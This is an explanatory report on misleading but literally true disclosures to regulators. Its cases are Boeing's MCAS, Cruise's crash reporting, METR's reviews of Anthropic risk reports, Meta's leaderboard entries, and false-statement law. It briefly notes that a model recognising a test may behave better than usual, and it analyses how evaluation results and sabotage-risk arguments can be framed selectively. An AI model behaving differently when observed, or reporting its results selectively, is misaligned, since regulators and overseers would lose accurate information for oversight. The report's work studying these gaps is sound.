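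The description was accurate, because MCAS is technically part of the Speed Trim system. But MCAS moves the stabiliser faster, and no commercial airliner had used it before. Boeing had put an earlier version on a military tanker, where it used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. On the 737 MAX, it relied on one sensor at a time and could move the stabiliser repeatedly. By comparing MCAS with Speed Trim, Boeing made it sound familiar and avoided a comparison with the tanker that would have given the FAA reason to ask why the safeguards had been dropped.

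Boeing told the Committee that it "did not hide MCAS", and that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and called it new, which the Committee accepts is true of some of Boeing's communications. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have asked for an issue paper on MCAS if they had fully understood the system. The FAA's disorganisation therefore explains part of the failure, though how large a part is unknown.

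### What the FAA's training group did not know

One FAA group decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another, with separate staff and managers, decided how much training pilots needed. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group, accurately at the time, that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that passenger flights would not normally make.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds too, including around takeoff and landing, and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the Committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing told the airworthiness group about the wider range but did not tell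 the training group. In August, the training group provisionally approved level B, partly because it believed that MCAS was still confined to the rare manoeuvre.

Boeing's 2015 description had become wrong without anyone at the company saying anything new. A developer's answer about an AI safeguard can similarly become outdated when engineers retrain the model.

In November 2016, the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". When a member of the training group asked about the session soon afterwards, the chief pilot did not mention what he had found. Within a week of the session, he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, with the note "We agreed not to reference MCAS since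 it's outside normal operating envelope".

That note is hard to classify. Each half of the sentence was arguably defensible, because the FAA had agreed to the deletion and MCAS still activated only when the aircraft's nose was unusually high relative to the oncoming air, or when a sensor wrongly indicated that it was. But the training group would have taken the note to mean that nothing had changed since 2015. Boeing admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the group through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the company's admission does not settle what he intended.

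The FAA also never learned about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in an internal document beside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. They updated the document six times between 2015 and 2018 but did not report the result to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review of their dealings with Boeing over MCAS. They found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no breach of the certification rules.

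### How the criminal case against Boeing ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, and agreed to suspend the case if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to the amount Boeing had saved on simulator training.

In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme (*United States v. The Boeing Company*, case history). A judge rejected a plea deal that December. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute in return for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The department wanted to avoid a trial partly because a jury might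 spare Boeing any further punishment.

The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families lost their appeal, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, on 31 March 2026. In May the appeals court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so Boeing has never stood trial for the deception it admitted.

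### A video that nobody explained

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car ran over her and stopped. Because it did not detect her underneath, it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash on a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and left out the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part did not play. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report on a form that required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and left out the dragging again. It sent NHTSA the full video that day, but did not correct the written account when it filed another report ten days after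 the crash. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California set out this sequence in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Cruise. They found that the company had intended to play the whole video at each meeting with officials and preferred to let the "video speak for itself" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Cruise at first believed that Californian officials had seen the dragging, but later discovered that streaming problems had hidden it. Some employees had known about the dragging beforehand but had not told the colleagues who briefed the regulators. Those colleagues learned of it while the video was playing, according to Axios'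 *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Even with a perfect connection, the video would have been a poor way to tell officials about the dragging. It lasted 45 seconds and showed nine views at once. Officials who had just heard a summary of a collision would naturally have watched for the collision, not for what happened after it. If Cruise's staff had described the dragging in one sentence, officials would have heard it even when the picture froze, and could have asked about it. Because the staff relied on the video, they could believe they had disclosed everything while the officials did not know there was more to ask about.

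The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise set out to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of supplying a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This does not necessarily conflict with the firm's finding about intent, because the charge concerned Cruise's written report, while the finding, in Cruise's summary, concerned the spoken briefings.

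Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. California had suspended its driverless permit within weeks of the crash. The state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, alleged that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and given it no video, InsideEVs reported. Cruise offered to settle that case in January 2024.

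### Which questions would have exposed the omissions?

Boeing's pilots left out the wider range of MCAS, and the training group had no way to see that anything was missing. Prosecutors wrote that the pilots "concealed" this range, but the omission was closer to selection than to concealment in the narrow sense, which leaves a visible gap.

| What the company did | Kind of answer | Question that could have exposed it |
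|---|---|---|
| Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim | Emphasis | What can MCAS do to the aircraft that Speed Trim cannot? |
| Boeing told one FAA group about the redesign but not the other | Selection | What has changed in MCAS since you briefed us in June 2015? |
| Boeing kept back the ten-second reaction | Selection | What was the slowest reaction in any test, and what would have happened to the aircraft? |
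| Cruise played the video without mentioning the dragging | Emphasis | What did the car do after it first stopped? |
| Cruise left the dragging out of its written report | Selection, which made the report false because the form asked for post-crash details | How far did the car travel between first touching the woman and its final stop? |

Small differences in wording matter. If the FAA had asked how long pilots take to react, Boeing could truthfully have replied "typically about four seconds". If it had asked for the slowest reaction, Boeing could not have chosen which result to report. NHTSA's form did ask for "post-crash details", but this let Cruise decide which details counted. If the form had asked for a distance, Cruise would have had to give a number, and any honest number would have included the 20 feet.

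The question about changes since 2015 is the most useful of the five, because an official could have asked it without suspecting anything. The training group's approval in August 2016 assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane", as Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote. Before publishing the final decision, the FAA could have asked Boeing to confirm in writing that there had been none. Boeing would have had to disclose the redesign or make a false statement on the record. The member of the training group who asked about the simulator session was close to the right subject, but the question was so open that it was easy to answer without mentioning MCAS.

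The FAA could also have shared information between its own groups, since its airworthiness group already knew about the wider range. The AI Office also divides its work between units, and a developer that briefs one unit may sincerely believe it has told the regulator.

A regulator can ask a good question and still get a wrong answer. In June 2016, an adviser at Boeing asked a colleague what would happen if the sensor that MCAS relied on was faulty, and the colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". MCAS kept running on both flights that crashed. If the FAA had asked, it might have received the same mistaken assurance, perhaps from an engineer who believed it. To find the error, someone had to feed the software a false reading and watch what it did. The European Commission's power to test models itself would let it check an AI safeguard in the same way.

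### Why two opened files say little about the rest

House staff spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Investigators open a company's files after a disaster. A company that misled its regulator about a system that happened to work would probably never face such an investigation, so we can't tell from these two cases how often companies frame their answers selectively. Similar records might turn up after disasters whether one company in a hundred did it or most did.

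Hindsight also affects how we read the records. If MCAS had never failed, the 2013 minutes about names and manuals might have looked like routine cost control. Investigators also choose what to stress, just as companies do. The Justice Department dated the conspiracy from November 2016 and blamed two pilots, which left the 2013 plan outside the case. The House report, written by the Committee's Democratic staff, emphasized that plan. To estimate how common the practice is, researchers would need a random sample of company files, including those of companies whose products have harmed nobody.

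## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' accounts?

Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's public account with its internal records even when there has been no disaster. Since 2025, a few AI developers have let reviewers read private material and publish an opinion of it. Many of these reviews come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, and most of those discussed here concern Anthropic's risk reports. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, and is the closest public equivalent of a reply to a regulator.

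Anthropic gave METR both a redacted and an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would not. METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. It depended on the developer for most of what it read, as a regulator does.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR has since judged three more of Anthropic's arguments in enough detail to compare.

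| METR's review | What Anthropic argued | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage | Agreed | Generally clear, with some weak reasoning |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |
| November 2026 | Models in use by mid-July pose little risk of catastrophe through automated research | Agreed | Understated how much research had sped up |

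METR's objections in March were mostly about how much Anthropic's tests could prove, and it had few complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

The May review was harsher. METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of how few people took part, how coarse the answer options were, and how Anthropic framed it. METR also found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A survey that asked only whether the model could replace a researcher could miss such a speedup, because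 someone who works twice as fast with the model could still truthfully answer no.

Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted one missing response as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. The company could truthfully report that everyone who answered said no, but not that all 20 did. Even 19 "no" answers out of 19 are compatible with about 15% of all the company's researchers thinking the answer is yes. The person who left the question blank may also have been the one who was unsure.

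The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal tests, monitoring and the survey. METR assessed what the report contained but, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May based on the report alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. In March too, it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator judging a model before release has no such evidence, so it should be cautious about relying on a reviewer's agreement reached after release.

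Anthropic revised both documents during the reviews, and METR published two assessments of each, one of the original text and one of the revision. It recommended reading the first. Publishing both preserved a record of what Anthropic had written before anyone objected.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The November review concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company sets for itself. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to help double the pace at which the company's models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy defines doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" such a doubling.

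Anthropic's public report in August said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

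This could happen without any sentence in the public version being false. Factors of 1.97 and 1.1 are both less than 2, and a reader could not tell which Anthropic meant. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have assumed the worst value the wording allowed, just under 2, and in this case would have been right. But even that buyer would not have considered that the true figure might be above 2, because the public wording ruled it out.

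Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. The private report also said that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the August report covered. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR criticised the public version for sounding more certain than the private one on a question where a slight error would have changed the answer.

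### What Anthropic told investors

In the autumn, Anthropic had to describe the same matter to a different audience because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus with the SEC on 26 October, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner compared the three versions.

| Date | Document | What it said about acceleration |
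|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster by "less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

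The original warning was true, but it described as possible something that, according to the next version, had already happened. Someone who read only the first version would have had no reason to ask when it happened. The second amendment also removed a statement that Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

These changes don't prove that the August report was wrong. It described the company's position in mid-July, while the November determination was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. Since the policy counts both observation and expectation, Anthropic could move from "not yet" to "met" without any new measurement. Zinner points out that an outsider could at least examine the evidence for an acceleration that had already happened. The prospectus does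 not say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

In a report dated the day before the second amendment, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both documents can be true because the report covers a single model and the amendment covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully answered no if a regulator asked whether its newest model met the threshold, and yes if the regulator asked whether the company had met it.

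Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. To learn of it, investors had to find one paragraph in a very long document. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the original filing contained little about risks to everyone else. Reading 69,800 words at 250 words a minute takes more than four and a half hours.

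The two audiences may also have wanted different news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a commentator on AI, describes using AI to improve AI as the core of the prospectus's business plan. Faster research might appeal to an investor for the same reason it would worry a safety regulator. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus played down the dangers so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Regulators should collect what a developer has told other audiences, as SEC staff do with conference calls. Here the comparison revealed a change of position that no single document explained.

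### Evidence that METR could not show

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation at Anthropic, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information from the published text.

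Anthropic used that right to remove more than half of the evidence that METR considered most useful in reaching its conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential details that could help rivals speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

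These redactions are concealment in the narrow sense, because readers can see that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research, and forecasts for future models.

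The redactions alone don't justify assuming that the missing evidence was bad for Anthropic, because unravelling stops when disclosure harms the company. Publishing details that help rivals does that whether the details are reassuring or alarming. METR had also taken the hidden evidence into account in its conclusions, so the redactions did not change the verdict. They did prevent readers from checking it, which matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

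The published part was still useful. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded on 6 November from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic announced the same result four days later, though it based this on its expectations.

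Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a reason not to publish the redacted material, but a weaker reason not to share it with a regulator that keeps replies confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but suggested that Congress should ask to see the full version and subpoena the company.

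METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, which left a gap unrelated to redaction. We know about it only because METR reported it, and the public record doesn't show what the check would have found.

The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how freely the reviewer can write. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed only minor points. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so there was probably much less for Anthropic to redact than if they had been shown more.

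### A report that companies could leave silently

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to assess the risks of AI systems that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. The report's procedure is as interesting to a regulator as its findings.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which left out any non-public facts the companies hadn't approved. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits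 and additions in response to their comments.

METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports to companies for approval. It also wrote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and explained why in unusual detail.

A company could withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers know that four companies finished but cannot tell how many started. If six had started and the two with the worst private reports had withdrawn, the published report would look the same, though nothing suggests that this happened. The four companies that stayed could also assess the private reports before deciding what to release, which a developer answering the European Commission cannot do.

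METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and the text doesn't note these removals. METR's rule is a reasonable way to keep a report readable, but companies may have removed material even when a report's redaction statement lists no redactions.

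METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit for this reason and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

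Each of these decisions is easy to defend, because a careful reviewer should leave out claims it can't support. But if a reviewer applies that standard only to unflattering claims, its report will favour the companies even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and outsiders can't measure how much the report favoured the companies, if it did. The loss of comparisons is easier to assess, because a regulator with 30 developers to supervise mainly wants to know which ones to examine first, and the report was written to leave that out.

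The same pressure appears in the November investigation. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. METR says it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, among other bodies, while AI companies give METR access and free use of their models. The Office therefore gets some of its expertise from people who need the goodwill of the companies it supervises. It can't easily avoid this, because few others have seen the companies' internal records.

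### The best of 27

Reviewers can sometimes find selective reporting without a company's cooperation. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for example, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private model versions that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena.

If 27 versions were equally good and only normally distributed noise separated their scores, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. Each score has a 97.4% chance of being less than 1.95 standard deviations above the average, so the chance that all 27 are is 0.974^27, or about 0.5. The highest score therefore beats the average by more than 1.95 standard deviations about half the time, and its average lead is 2.0 standard deviations.

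Suppose a rival has an equally good model but enters it only once. Each of the 28 entries is equally likely to come first, so the rival has a 1 in 28 chance of beating Meta's best score. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, Meta's published score would be 20 points higher on average, and readers would mistake the gap for a difference in quality.

Meta's April 2025 announcement also shows how little a truthful label may help. Meta attributed the leaderboard score to an "experimental chat version" of its model. The version people could download was different and later ranked far lower. The word "experimental" warned readers who noticed it, but many would have remembered only the score.

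A company can also choose how to analyse the results after testing ends. METR used a score that combines many tests to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Without hiding any test results, a developer with the same data could have published 1.1 as evidence that little had changed or 2.9 as evidence of a dramatic acceleration. METR published the whole range, and regulators should expect developers to do the same.

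### Scores for transparency and answers without numbers

Some researchers compare companies using only what the companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the source of their training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the previous year's edition to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive.

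This kind of index is good for finding concealment, because a missing item is obvious in a list of 100. It is much less useful for finding selective disclosure, because an item can count as disclosed whether the company published all its results or only the ten best. Anthropic's August statement about acceleration would count as a disclosure in any such index, and only someone who had read the private version could tell that it was an understatement. A regulator could use a low score to decide whom to question, but a high score doesn't show that the published facts are representative.

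Voluntary questionnaires have a similar limit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one for the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the first round in 2025, and the OECD published their answers. The questions cover how an organisation identifies risks, tests and protects its systems, and deals with incidents.

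The answers show which practices companies are willing to describe in public and which companies report having a process, but not how well the processes work. A company can fully answer a question about whether it hires outsiders to attack its safeguards without saying how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. The developer in the invented safeguard case could describe its testing accurately and at length without mentioning the 50 runs or 20 failures. Because companies aren't asked for such numbers, readers can't treat their absence as a bad sign.

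Specific questions can get more useful answers even when answering is voluntary. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The checklist had a narrower purpose than the OECD's questions, because METR already had results and wanted to know whether it could rely on them.

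### Why Anthropic appears so often

Almost all the criticisms of risk reports described here concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes long risk reports and has let METR compare them with private versions. We know its August report understated the acceleration because Anthropic gave METR the figures that showed this. A company that publishes a short statement and allows no outside reviewers can't receive a verdict like the one in May, however poor its evidence is.

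In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, the commentator who criticised the prospectus, was grateful for the August report. Its 186 pages revealed a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He took the report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He also noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

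Anthropic's openness was also selective, since it chose when to admit METR and which of METR's requests to accept. But if a regulator ranked developers by how few faults reviewers had found in their reports, Anthropic would be near the bottom and the top places would go to companies that had never let anyone look.

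## When does the law punish a true but misleading answer?

If a developer knows that a figure is about 1.97 and writes only that it is "less than 2", its legal risk depends on which law applies. Some laws forbid only false statements, while others also forbid half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they omit. The developer's lawyers will know which kind of law applies and can word an answer to stay just within it.

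### Literally true answers in American courts

In 1966, a creditor's lawyer questioned the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath about the assets of his company, which could not pay its debts. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he truthfully said no. Asked whether he had ever had one, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was also true, but Bronston had previously held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000.

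A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The justices accepted that his answer implied, perhaps intentionally, that he had never had a personal account. But the perjury statute punishes witnesses for stating something they don't believe, not for implying it. The lawyer could have noticed that Bronston had answered about the company instead of himself, and settled the matter with one more question. "The burden is on the questioner to pin the witness down," the Court wrote. It also worried that honest witnesses, who often answer slightly off the point, would be afraid to testify if juries could guess at their motives.

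This reasoning fits evasive answers better than selective ones. If an official asks for ten results and receives ten clean ones, nothing in the reply shows that others were left out. The Court drew a similar distinction when it discussed the trial judge's example to the jury, in which someone enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. The justices doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because it understates the number the question asked for. A developer could not rely on *Bronston* if it was asked how many runs failed and answered "five" when the number was 20.

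The Court also noted that the law of fraud is stricter. It can punish people for creating a false impression with selected true statements, because they choose and arrange what they say, whereas the lawyers and the judge largely control testimony in court. A written reply to a regulator falls between the two. The regulator asks the questions, but the company selects and arranges the facts without being cross-examined as it writes. This is a good reason to hold such replies to a stricter standard than testimony.

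American laws against false statements often don't punish a true but misleading answer. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, a federal agency's loan servicer billed him for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson phoned to dispute the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under a law against making "any false statement" to influence the agency, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because his statements were at least misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and held that "false" means "not true". The opinion gives the example of a surgeon who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times but leaves out that only one patient survived, which is misleading but not false. The Court also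 pointed out that Congress wrote "false or misleading" in other laws when it wanted to cover both.

The justices sent Thompson's case back so that the lower court could decide whether his statements were false in context. Justice Alito gave an example of how context matters. A mother asks her daughter whether she ate all 12 cookies on a plate, and the girl, who did, says "I ate three." Alito considered this answer false because, in reply to that question, it means that she ate only three.

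By the same reasoning, whether a selective answer is false can depend on how the regulator words the question. Suppose a developer has done more than ten evaluation runs and sends the results of only ten good ones. If the regulator asked for "the results of ten evaluation runs", the developer has implied nothing about how many others exist. If the regulator asked for the results of all runs, the developer has lied, because its reply means that there were only ten.

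### When leaving something out is an offence

An answer to a US agency can be a crime even if it isn't given under oath. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statements*, prohibits knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to the government or concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The offence can include half-truths and partial answers on a form. But according to the department's *Concealment—Failure to Disclose*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant had a duty to disclose the missing facts.

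Courts have interpreted that duty narrowly. An appeals court found that David Safavian, a former federal official, had no duty to disclose the facts he had left out. Since then, as the lawyers Nitz and Damrau explain, courts have looked for a specific requirement to disclose specific information. In *United States v. White Eagle*, another appeals court reversed the conviction of a government employee who had not reported a fraudulent scheme, because the regulation prosecutors relied on only required employees to report "waste, fraud, or abuse" in general.

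Specific questions make prosecution easier. In *United States v. Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation* (1966), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how a jury convicted a chemical company and others that had not disclosed certain payments when asked about them. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, prosecutors accused a lawyer of hiding the extent of his public relations work for Ukraine. The judge found that he could have had a duty to disclose it, partly because the form that foreign agents have to fill in includes detailed questions about such work.

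Safavian and Craig both argued that they had communicated with the government voluntarily. The argument succeeded for Safavian, but the judge in Craig's case rejected it. A jury then acquitted Craig, so no appeals court has had to reconcile the two decisions. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advises companies that volunteer information to check whether it omits anything they might have a legal duty to include.

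Investors have more protection against half-truths, but not against silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would limit ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41% and an investor sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even if another rule required the company to disclose it. They can sue only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that breaks its disclosure rules by staying silent.

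This distinction gives a company a reason to say less. A developer that tells investors "the safeguard held in all ten runs" may have to mention the 20 failures, but it may not have to if it never mentions the safeguard. Documents that register shares for sale are an exception, because the Securities Act of 1933 also forbids omitting material facts that the law requires them to include. That rule covered Anthropic's prospectus but not its August risk report, which may help explain why the prospectus became more explicit with each amendment.

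### The EU's rule and the Facebook fine

The AI Act is much stricter on paper. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission doesn't have to show intent to mislead, because negligence is enough. The text also doesn't require the information to be material, although the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement when it sets the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

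"Incomplete" may cover less than it seems to. A request has to specify the information required, so a developer that is asked for ten results and sends ten has arguably sent a complete reply. Any case against it would have to rest on "misleading". It is also unclear whether the Article covers documents that a developer volunteers. The Article applies to a developer that failed to comply with a formal request "or supplied" misleading information, and lawyers could argue over whether that information must have been supplied in response to such a request. This could matter because OpenAI and Anthropic handed over their first documents voluntarily.

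By early December 2026 the Commission had only sent requests under the Act, so the best guide to how it might use this power is a similar rule in merger law. When Facebook asked for permission to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it would have no reliable automated way to match the two services' users. Officials asked about this on 18 September, and Facebook repeated the claim five days later, according to the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017). The Commission approved the purchase on 3 October. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts.

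The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company €110 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Facebook might have defended its answer by pointing to the word "reliable", since a system can match accounts automatically and still make too many mistakes. Instead it admitted the infringement, which reduced the fine. The Commission called Facebook's conduct "at least negligent" and did not have to decide whether it was deliberate.

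The misleading answer did not change the outcome. In 2014, officials also considered what would happen if matching were possible and concluded that the purchase would still not harm competition. The Commission fined Facebook anyway, because companies must give correct information whether or not it affects the decision.

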